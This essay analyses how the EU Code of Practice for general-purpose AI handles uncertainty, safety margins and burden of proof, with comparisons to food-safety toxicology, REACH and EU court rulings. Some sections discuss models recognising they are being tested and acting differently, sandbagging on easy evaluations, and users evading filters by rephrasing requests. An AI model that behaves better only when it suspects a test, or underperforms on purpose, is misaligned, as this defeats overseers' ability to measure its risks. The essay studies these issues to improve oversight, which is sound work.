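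EU food scientists face the same limitation. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for EFSA, notes that a statistical analysis of one data set with one model captures only part of the uncertainty, so experts have to judge the rest.

### When the model suspects a test

Advanced models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures on this that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company examined transcripts of automated tests of the model's behaviour, together with readings of its internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to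 36 per cent for three earlier models.

Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety. But according to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects it is being tested, or by how much.

A correction is impossible without that information. Suppose a model has 60 opportunities to deceive a user and never does, but in 43 per cent of cases it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Only about 34 cases then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper limit on its rate of deception rises from 4.9 to 8.4 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, all 60 cases count and the limit stays at 4.9 per cent.

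The Code's definition of deception includes a model underperforming when it detects that it is being evaluated, and companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce this risk. The Code does not explicitly require them to estimate how much such underperformance has distorted their results. Anthropic does list models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its own analysis. In a heading in its August *Risk Report* (2026), it says that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

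### From test results to a probability of harm

Under Measure 3.3, the company traces how each scenario could lead to harm. In the hospital scenario, four steps have to happen within a year for harm to occur. The probabilities below are invented, except for the third, which is the upper limit from the 60 attempts. Each is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
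|---|---|
| A criminal group tries to use the model for an attack | 50% |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 20% |
| The model finds a way into the network | 4.9% |
| The hospital fails to stop the attack in time | 10% |

Multiplying them gives a yearly probability of about 1 in 2,000. The 60 attempts provide evidence about only the third step. The company must test its safeguards separately, and it needs evidence from outside the model for the first and last steps.

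The result also depends on how the company defines the event. If the group can make 100 independent attempts, the third probability rises from 4.9 to about 99 per cent and the total to about 1 in 100. Gasiola and colleagues similarly point out that harm from AI systems in general may be very unlikely in any one interaction but quite likely over a year of use. The Code does not specify a time period or a unit for the estimate. A company that used the observed frequency of zero for the third step would calculate a total risk of zero, however high the other probabilities were.

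Companies do not have to calculate anything like this. Measure 3.4 accepts a probability distribution, but it also accepts a score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

### What the company must disclose

Measure 7.3(1)(b) requires the Model Report to explain the company's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. In the hospital example, this would cover assumptions about who has access to the model and which hacking tools users could connect to it. The wording does not cover a small sample, poor elicitation or a model that may detect that it is being tested.

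Other parts of the measure fill some of this gap. The company must report all relevant test results, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. It must justify its risk estimates and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may miss a common fault. If a software error spoiled one attempt in ten, all five would look normal 59 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it has to suspect a problem first.

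The Office can therefore learn a lot about each test's weaknesses. But no provision clearly requires the company to consider those weaknesses together and state how far the true risk might be from its estimate.

### How EFSA lists and combines uncertainties

EFSA's scientists must do this in every assessment, except routine ones that follow a standard procedure without complications. Benford and colleagues ask them to look for uncertainty in both their evidence and their methods. Measurements may be inaccurate, samples small or studies missing, or the evidence may come from conditions unlike those being assessed. The methods may leave out relevant factors or rely on a poor model. The scientists report the uncertainties they find, preferably in a list or table, and concentrate on those that could change the answer most.

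They also have to define the question well enough that someone could, at least in principle, establish the true answer. "Will criminals use this model to disable a hospital network in the EU within 12 months?" comes much closer to that standard than "Is the cyber risk high?", which is too vague to meet it.

The scientists then combine the uncertainties by calculation or expert judgement, and they should state the overall result as a probability wherever they can. One simple method needs only rough limits. In an example from the guidance, experts think there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a food contains over 10 mg/kg of a substance, and less than a 5 per cent chance that people eat over 0.2 kg of the food a day. Adding the two chances gives less than a 15 per cent chance that people consume over 2 mg of the substance a day. This holds even if the two uncertainties are related.

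A company could use the same method for the hospital test. Suppose its experts accept the statistical result as a 5 per cent chance that the model's success rate exceeds 4.9 per cent under test conditions, and also think there is less than a 10 per cent chance that skilled attackers would succeed more than three times as often. They can then report less than a 15 per cent chance that attackers would succeed in more than about 15 per cent of attempts. The figure relies on judgement, but the AI Office could see which judgements went into it and challenge them.

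The scientists may still be unable to quantify some uncertainties. They then describe the cause and their assumptions, but they must not call the uncertainty "minor" or "unlikely" to matter. Benford and colleagues argue that if the scientists know enough to use such a word, they know enough to include the uncertainty in their probability, at least roughly.

EFSA tried out a draft of this guidance in several assessments, including one on the slaughter of pregnant livestock, *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*. For two of the questions, experts gave structured judgements and EFSA quantified the uncertainty statistically. For the others, its panel relied on a literature review.

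### What the Code gains and loses by accepting words

Because the Code accepts estimates in words, a company can report a risk even when it has no defensible number. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 above looks precise, but three of its four inputs are invented. If a company had to produce such a figure, it might present guesses as measurements or leave out risks that are hard to quantify.

Benford and colleagues reply that experts who find a number too precise should give a wider range, and should report the assessment as inconclusive if they cannot exclude any probability from 0 to 100 per cent. This answers the worry about false precision well, and it would also prevent a company from presenting complete ignorance as a "moderate" risk.

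The main drawback of describing probabilities in words is ambiguity. In November 2026, METR (2026) described itself as uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. On EFSA's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 per cent, which is high for an event with potentially catastrophic consequences. METR may not have meant that, and another reader might take the word to mean 1 per cent. EFSA's scale is also too coarse for the rarest disasters, because its lowest category, 0 to 1 per cent, includes both one in a million and one in 200, although scientists using the scale may give a narrower range.

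Verbal risk ratings can also leave unclear how an estimate has changed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Raising the estimate for that reason was cautious, but the two labels do not show whether Anthropic's best guess had risen or only the range of possibilities had widened. A probability distribution would show both the best guess and the range.

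It is also harder to check how a company has combined several verbal estimates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is "very unlikely". The headings of the four supporting arguments use weaker terms, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four separate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they do not all depend on the same evidence. To check this, a reader would need a number for each argument and an account of how far they overlap. Benford and colleagues advise against combining verbal ratings through a matrix or fixed rule without an explicit reason for that rule.

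The Code could have followed EFSA's compromise, which allows verbal terms but puts the probability range beside them, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". The AI Office might still ask for this, since Measure 3.4 requires state-of-the-art methods of estimation. A company could answer that the same measure expressly allows qualitative estimates, and the wording probably supports that answer.

### How much testing is proportionate?

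Better estimates usually need more tests, but EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which evaluations to require. Some of them work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but they write in a personal capacity.

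They apply the three parts of the EU's proportionality test to evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the evaluation is. It is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

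Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which sections of code contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities, is highly realistic and seems to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if the results are inconclusive or there are signs of higher risk.

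Mougan and colleagues reconcile this approach with the precautionary principle by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are adequately confident in the risk estimate. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for more scrutiny, as it was in the March 2025 draft of the Code's proportionality recital. They do not say how much confidence is adequate, and they accept that the balancing requires a value judgement.

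Starting with tests that are easy to run is risky because a capable model could fail them through poor elicitation or sandbagging. The company would then be wrongly reassured and never run the harder tests. The Code increases this danger by exempting the lighter tests between full assessments from Appendix 3, including its rules on elicitation. Mougan and colleagues partly guard against it by requiring a model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously".

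They also think regulators should consider a company's size and whether it created its own constraints. A large company that set its own early release date would have little basis for complaining that a month of testing was too burdensome.

### Should companies have to use outside testers?

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, sets out providers' objections. It argues that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, citing Recital 114. It also argues that compulsory external testing would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit, because there are few qualified evaluators and no settled criteria for judging whether their tests are valid. It proposes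 that the Code encourage external tests rather than require them, and only if a model poses additional risks, the company lacks in-house expertise and it can find qualified evaluators.

The final text keeps external testing compulsory, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside testers for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the full process. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a possible source of additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

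The second exception largely answers the objection that there are too few evaluators. It is also one of the more precautionary rules in the Code, because a company must treat the lack of an outside test as added uncertainty, though the Code does not specify how much.

The Code is voluntary, so a company that prefers internal testing can try to show compliance with the Act in another way, which weakens the legal objection. The proposal to use outsiders only where a company lacks expertise also does not address the main reason for involving them, which is that even a company with excellent testers has a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

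Outside testing is not always a fully independent check, however. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days for its assessment, whereas Appendix 3.4 says at least 20 are appropriate for most risks and methods. METR relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, supplemented by its own tests. It worked without payment and approved the final summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text first. The Code requires outside evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the company's control, and readers of the summary cannot tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

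METR's assessment covered only AI research and development, and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluations to comply with the Code. But Appendix 3.5 mentions additional uncertainty only where there was no external evaluation. If an evaluation was short or relied heavily on the company's own data, the company has to allow for that in its safety margin.

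## Safety margins in the Code and in toxicology

A company that knows its tests are imperfect has to decide how far below its own limit a model must stay. Toxicologists have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s by dividing doses that seem safe in animals by a fixed number. Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires an allowance for error, but lets the company choose the size.

### Risk tiers and the margin below them

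Under Measure 4.1, a company must explain and justify in its Framework how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally does this with risk tiers, which must reflect the model's capabilities and may also reflect its propensities or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, so a company could define one as "breaks into at least half of the networks in a given test" but not as "dangerous to hospitals". There must also be at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

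The Framework describes the safeguards the company would need at each risk tier. A company may release a model that has reached a tier if it can justify that those safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The safety margin therefore matters both when the company judges whether a model is still below a tier and when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached one.

Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. They give examples for each area, and the last column shows how these apply to a hypothetical attack on a hospital network.

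| Area of uncertainty | The Code's example | In the hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | A new hacking tool lets the model attack networks that defeated it in tests |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments were inaccurate in the past | Skilled criminals succeed where the testers failed |
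| Safeguards | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them | Users share a prompt that gets past the model's refusals |

Both examples for the assessment concern how well the company measures the model. But the Code's glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the margin should arguably also allow for the company having set the tier itself in the wrong place.

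The Code does not set a number, unit or formula for the margin. Under Measure 7.2, the company must give "details of the safety margins incorporated" when it justifies its decision in the Model Report. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the decision depends on the safeguards. The Code expressly requires details of the margin only in this report, which the company completes after testing, so a company could choose the size of its margin once it knows the model's score.

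### From a harmless dose to a safe limit

Toxicologists usually start with an animal study. They might give groups of rats 0, 10, 50 or 250 mg of a substance per kilogram of body weight every day. If the rats on 250 mg develop liver damage and those on 50 mg show no harmful effect, 50 mg is the no-effect dose (formally, the no-observed-adverse-effect level).

People may be more sensitive than rats, and some people are more sensitive than others. Scientists therefore divide the no-effect dose by an uncertainty factor. This is normally 100, which is 10 for the difference between species multiplied by 10 for variation among humans.

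50 mg/kg per day ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg/kg per day

A person weighing 70 kg could then consume 35 mg a day over a lifetime. For a food additive, this limit is called the acceptable daily intake.

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out the case for the factor of 100 in 1954, relying heavily on judgement. Later researchers split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a substance and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. For the difference between species, the two parts are 4 and 2.5. These values are defaults, which apply only until someone has better data. If measurements show that rats and people remove a particular substance equally fast, scientists can replace the 4 with 1. The total factor then falls from 100 to 25, and the limit in the example rises to 2 mg/kg.

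Scientists add further factors when studies are missing or too short. Companies do the same under REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must assess the substance's safety and, where possible, calculate a "derived no-effect level", the exposure that people should not exceed. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance gives default assessment factors for this calculation.

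| Reason for the factor | EFSA default for food | REACH default |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between species | 10 | For rats, 4 for body size and metabolism × 2.5 for other differences |
| Differences between people | 10 | 10 for the general population, 5 for workers |
| 90-day study used for lifelong exposure | 2 | 2 |
| 28-day study used for lifelong exposure | Case by case | 6 |
| Every dose tested caused harm | Case by case | Usually 3, up to 10 |

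If the no-effect dose of 50 mg/kg came from a 28-day rat study, the total REACH factor for the general population would be 4 × 2.5 × 10 × 6 = 600, and the limit would be about 0.08 mg/kg. A lifetime study that found the same no-effect dose would remove the factor of 6 and raise the limit to 0.5 mg/kg. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to produce better evidence.

In one respect, REACH is a closer comparison for the Code than food law is, because the company does the calculation. The agency's factors are guidance, but a company that uses smaller ones has to justify them. Because the default factors are stated numbers, both sides can argue about specific values. ECETOC, the chemical industry's research body, has argued for smaller defaults, including 5 instead of 10 for variation in the general population.

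The no-effect dose has the same weakness as a test that a model never passes. If none of ten rats shows an effect, the true rate of harm at that dose could still be as high as 26 per cent. Small studies miss effects more easily, so they tend to produce higher no-effect doses and more lenient limits. EFSA therefore prefers to fit a curve to all the results and estimate the dose that causes a small, specified amount of harm. It uses the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose, so poor data widen the range and lead to a stricter limit.

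### Substances with no known safe dose

Scientists generally assume that even a very small dose of a carcinogen that damages DNA may carry some risk, so they do not set an acceptable daily intake. EFSA instead calculates a margin of exposure by dividing a dose known to cause a certain amount of cancer in animals by the dose that people consume. The animal dose is usually the lower confidence limit of the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10 per cent of animals.

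In 2005 EFSA advised that a margin of 10,000 or more would be of low concern for public health. A factor of 100 again covers differences between species and between people. A second factor of 100 covers differences in how well people's cells repair DNA and control their growth, and uncertainty about the effects of doses below the one that caused the tumours. If cancer risk fell in proportion to the dose, a margin of 10,000 would reduce a 10 per cent risk to 1 in 100,000. But EFSA does not treat the margin as a probability, because nobody has measured the dose-response curve at such low doses.

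Acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, falls far short of this margin. In 2015 EFSA used a reference dose of 0.17 mg/kg a day. The average adult consumed about 0.0004 mg/kg a day, which gives a margin of 425. For toddlers who consumed the most, the margin was 50. EFSA concluded that acrylamide was a concern, although human studies had not shown that acrylamide in food causes cancer.

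Dangerous AI capabilities are more like these carcinogens than like ordinary food additives, because nobody has established a harmless level. But even EFSA's margin of exposure depends on measuring how much harm occurs at a known dose and how much of the substance people consume, and AI developers lack both measurements.

### The same method with a test score

Suppose a company sets a tier for cyber offence at 60 per cent on a test of hacking tasks, and its model scores 35 per cent. The company adds 10 points in case its testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and another 10 for growth in that ability before the next assessment. These figures are invented.

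35 + 10 + 10 = 55 per cent

The adjusted score is 5 points below the tier, so the company treats the model as not having reached it. The calculation resembles the one for the food additive, but much less evidence supports its steps.

One problem is deciding whether to add margins to test scores or multiply the scores by factors. If skilled attackers would score 1.4 times as high as the testers, and growth would raise the result by the same factor, the adjusted score would be 35 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 69 per cent, well above the tier. Toxicologists divide by factors because they can compare doses in different species and people as ratios. Nobody has shown that test scores can be compared this way, or that errors in them add up in points. A ten-point difference may also mean different things on different parts of the scale, since the last tasks a model learns to solve are often the hardest.

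The larger problem is that the company does not know how much harm each score represents. The next table gives three invented examples of how the score could relate to the number of successful attacks on hospitals in a year.

| Score | Harm rises steadily | Harm jumps at 50% | Harm levels off early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| 55% | 11 | 30 | 20 |
| 60% (the tier) | 12 | 31 | 20 |

The same score and margin can mean different levels of danger, depending on how harm increases with the score. If harm rises steadily, a model at 55 per cent is slightly less dangerous than one at the tier. If harm jumps at 50 per cent, the tier is too high, and a model that really is at 55 per cent causes almost as much damage as one at the tier. If harm levels off early, most of it is already present at 35 per cent, and keeping the model below the tier achieves little.

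A dose-response curve would show the company which relation is correct. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt for the Code, warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to a model's capacity for real-world harm. Researchers cannot establish that mapping as toxicologists would, by giving different groups different doses and counting how many are harmed. They can study parts of the relation, for example by measuring at what score a model starts to help novices complete a laboratory task. But the relation can change over time. If hospitals fix flaws in their software, the same score may represent less danger.

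The calculation also leaves out the third area of uncertainty, safeguards, because the test measures the model's underlying ability. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in tests, but users later find a way to get half of them through. The model would then answer 50 times as many dangerous requests with no change in its score. A company whose model has passed the tier needs a separate margin for safeguard failures, which it cannot measure in points on a hacking test.

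### A margin measured in hours

Time horizons are a more reliable basis than test scores for part of the calculation. METR's November 2025 template includes an example tier for a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert 40 hours. Suppose the company's next full assessment is six months away. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons will grow by a factor of about 3.2 (2^(6/3.6)) over that period. To stay below the tier until then, the model's horizon would have to be less than about 12.6 hours now.

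If the company also allows for the possible 2.3-fold error in human task times that ErnestScribbler calculated, this limit falls to about 5.5 hours. The total factor is about 7, and both parts come from published data. It is still only a rough guide. METR's trend describes successive new models, so it probably overstates how much a single model improves after assessment. Most of METR's tasks are also not hacking challenges.

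Where to set the tier is still a matter of judgement. METR's August 2025 template set its example tier for automating AI research at projects that take experts 8 hours. In November METR raised this to 40 hours, a fivefold increase that is almost as large as the entire margin described above. METR does not present these tiers as recommendations and does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. But a signatory may revise its own tiers in the same way if it justifies them in its Framework.

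A company can also state its limit as a probability, which makes the margin easier to interpret than one measured in test points. METR's template cites one proposal that allows "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If a company applied that limit to the hospital scenario alone, the earlier estimate of 1 in 2,000 would leave a margin of about 200. With the estimate of 1 in 100 for repeated attempts, the margin would be 10. However, most of the inputs to that estimate were invented.

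### What companies disclose about their margins

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not mention margins, so the public may never see the details about them that the AI Office receives.

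OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure. In the example it gives of applying them, OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, so it treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

This rule works as a margin because its effect depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose the threshold were a 3 per cent success rate on break-in attempts. The earlier test with 60 failures could not rule out that rate, so OpenAI would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. A test with 299 failures could rule it out. As with EFSA's preferred method for doses, weak data lead to stricter treatment, and more testing can relax it. But the rule does not cover improvements made after the assessment, and OpenAI describes it as something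 it has done, not as a commitment for every case. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, but does not state how much higher the true level might be.

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. At the second CBRN tier, a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a tier, but its description of them gives no figures. Without the figures, an outsider cannot tell how close a model is to the next tier.

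OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. That may be sensible for influence campaigns, whose effects depend on how people use the model, but the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain a tier for manipulation, but if it doesn't, there is no limit from which to measure a safety margin.

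Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its margin as a "safety buffer". Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds below them. The thresholds are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. The buffer directly addresses the Code's first area of uncertainty, growth in capabilities, but Google does not quantify it when explaining the method.

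When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This can be reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but it also allows the company to reduce its buffer just when a model has used it up. Readers would need the old and new figures to tell whether the company had reduced the buffer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

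Google explains why its allowance for poor elicitation differs between risks. Its evaluations have to be conservative where outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. Google does not expect this for the automation of AI research, because no other group is likely to try much harder than it does. For that risk, it may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. The Code requires a margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which calls for this kind of reasoning, even though the result here is a smaller allowance.

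METR's template repeats the Code's three areas of uncertainty almost word for word and adds no number. The August version summarises the approach as applying margins "based on uncertainty levels". It is more specific about safeguards, noting that many requests could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes and that users may get past a filter by rephrasing a harmful request to sound innocent. A company that copied these passages would have identified the right problems but would still have to decide how much to allow for them.

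A margin also gives little protection if a company can set it aside when a competitor takes more risk. Signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover this situation, at a July 2026 meeting. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

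### Should there be default margins?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the Code for turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The safety margin is one of the Code's less concrete parts, for good reasons. Nobody could say how much protection a default margin of 20 points gave, however scientific it looked, without a known relation between score and harm. Twenty points may represent a few months of progress on one test and several years on another. Developers also replace tests quickly as models master them, so a fixed number could soon refer to a test that no longer distinguishes between models.

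Companies' policies also differ in what they try to prevent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere, another signatory, emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. The same margin would not suit both kinds of policy. Anthropic praised California's AI safety law, SB 53, for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures, and the same argument applies to margins. A default margin could even lower standards, because a company that had met it might stop looking for reasons to allow a wider one.

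Supporters of defaults can point out that toxicologists did not wait for complete data either. Lehman and Fitzhugh defended a 100-fold safety factor decades before researchers could explain its parts. A default would stop companies from choosing a margin after seeing the score, and would let the AI Office compare companies. It could also penalize missing evidence, as REACH does. For example, if a lack of outside testers automatically added 5 points to a model's score, companies close to a tier would have a strong reason to search harder for testers.

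However, Lehman and Fitzhugh had a measured dose to divide. They used judgement to get from animals to people, whereas an AI company also needs judgement to decide where its tier should be. This makes a default margin easy to get around. A company that had to add 20 points to its score could raise its tier from 60 to 80 per cent, and the margin would have no effect. A chemical company cannot do the same with a no-effect dose, because the animal study determines it. Default margins would therefore achieve little without a common standard for tiers.

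A default method would be more useful for now than a default number. Companies could state a separate allowance for each of the Code's three areas, give their evidence for it, and fix it in the Framework before testing the model. For growth in capabilities, they could use the forecasts that the Code already requires. According to the European Commission, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office works towards applying the Code coherently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at a Taskforce meeting considered combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view. A shared forecast would make it harder for one company to assume unusually slow growth.

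Companies could use their own record to decide how much margin to allow for poor elicitation, since the Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose that users or outside researchers later got 3, 6, 8, 11 and 17 points more out of a company's last five models than its testers had. An allowance of 10 points would have been enough for only three of the five, so if the company chose 10 points again, it would have to explain why it expected to do better this time. If the AI Office collected such records from several companies, it could eventually use them to set a default for this part of the margin.

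## Who must prove what, and who sets the acceptable level of risk

However wide the safety margin, some tests will leave a company unable to tell whether its model is too dangerous to release. Whether the model is released then depends on who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive test leads to release if someone has to show that the model is dangerous before anyone can stop it, but keeps the model off the market if the company has to show that it is safe enough. The Code puts the burden on the company, but also lets the company judge whether it has met that burden.

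### The company has to justify going ahead

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company with inconclusive tests of a model's hacking skills therefore cannot release the model merely because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. If the company cannot find the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must deal with them before it proceeds. The Code requires it to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

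The company must justify its decisions about acceptable risk in two documents. In its Framework, under Measure 4.1(3), it must explain how its tiers or other criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable. In the Model Report, under Measure 7.2(1), it must give a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks of that model. Either explanation can fail even if the other is sound, because the tiers may be too lenient or the tests too weak to show which tier the model has reached.

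Measure 4.1(3) covers each risk and the overall systemic risk, so a company cannot simply approve its risks one by one. Suppose it accepts a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9 per cent. The company would have to justify that figure too, and might have to lower its limit for each risk to do so.

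The Code does not specify how convincing the justification has to be. Lawyers call this the standard of proof and distinguish it from the burden of proof. If a company's experts are 70 per cent sure that a model is below a dangerous tier, that would meet a standard of "more likely than not" but not one of "beyond reasonable doubt". The safety margin pushes companies towards a stricter standard, but they choose the size of the margin themselves.

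Recital (a) comes closest to setting a standard, though it concerns a company's methods more than its decision to release a model. Signatories recognise that an appropriate measure will often have to match or exceed the state of the art. A less advanced method is enough only if it has "conclusively ruled out" systemic risk. A simple test showing that a model cannot write a working program might conclusively rule out the risk of large-scale cyber-attacks. Sixty failed attempts to break into a network would not be enough, because the model's true success rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

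Missing evidence counts against the product in both *Pfizer* and recital (a). The court in *Pfizer* allowed the authorities to act before there was conclusive evidence of danger, and recital (a) requires a company to have conclusive evidence of safety before it can take a shortcut.

The recital has limited reach because the measures on testing, risk modelling and risk estimation already require state-of-the-art methods without this exception. It matters more for measures that require only "appropriate" steps, such as the one on safety mitigations. The Code's glossary lets a company meet that requirement through best practice, meaning whatever providers generally accept as working best. This is a lower standard than the state of the art. The company must keep track of its reasons for relying on best practice and give them to the AI Office on request.

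### How other EU laws treat doubt

One of the strictest EU rules on doubt comes from a dispute over cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area for birds. In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed a producers' association to fish for cockles there by machine. Two conservation groups objected that the machines damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm. A Dutch court asked the European Court of Justice what the Habitats Directive, the EU law on protected sites, required in such a case. The Court answered in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004) (C-127/02), usually known as *Waddenzee*.

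The court held that an authority must assess a project if objective information cannot exclude a significant effect on the site. The authority must then refuse the project unless it has made certain that the site's integrity will not suffer, which means that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". The court said that this test incorporates the precautionary principle and that a less strict one would not protect the sites as effectively.

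The directive does let a government approve a harmful project if there is no alternative, an overriding public interest requires it, and the government compensates for the damage. The government therefore has to decide separately whether harm is likely and whether it is worth accepting. The Code uses the word "acceptable" for both. A company might accept a risk because the harm is very unlikely or because it thinks the model's benefits outweigh the harm, and Measure 4.1 does not explicitly require it to separate these reasons.

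EU pesticide law also requires a company applying for authorisation to prove that its product meets the legal requirements. A member state then makes an "independent, objective and transparent assessment" and normally has 12 months to decide. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), activists were tried for damaging cans of glyphosate weedkiller in French shops in 2016. They thought these rules were not enough and cited the precautionary principle in their defence. The criminal court asked whether the law could satisfy the principle if applicants alone carried out the tests, analyses and evaluations.

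The European Court of Justice (2019) ruled that lawmakers had to give the authorities enough information to assess health risks adequately, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. It found no manifest error in the system, and it announced in *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) that the procedural rules were valid. PAN Europe (2024), which campaigns against pesticides, notes that the court relied on the tests being regulated and standardised. The authorities may not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight, and must also consider evidence that contradicts them.

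AI companies also produce most of the evidence about their own products. *Blaise* suggests that this is compatible with precaution if a public authority examines the evidence and can reach a different conclusion. But the pesticide authority examines it before the product goes on sale.

REACH is less demanding. Its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it, and must provide more data for larger quantities. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the registration file is complete, normally within three weeks, but does not judge then whether the data are adequate. It later examines only some files in depth. For certain substances of very high concern, the company needs an authorisation, for which it must show either that it controls the risks adequately or that the benefits outweigh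 them and no suitable alternative exists.

| Rules | What someone must show | Who judges this before the activity or sale |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites | No reasonable scientific doubt that the site will be unharmed | A public authority |
| Pesticide products | The product meets the legal requirements | A member state |
| REACH registration | The file contains the required data | The chemicals agency, for completeness only |
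| The Code | The risks are acceptable under the company's criteria | The company |

The Code most resembles REACH registration, since in both cases the company assesses its own product and sends a file to a public body. But REACH lists the studies each file must contain, so the agency can quickly notice a missing one. Under the Code, the company chooses its own tests, so the AI Office has to work out whether a different test would have revealed more.

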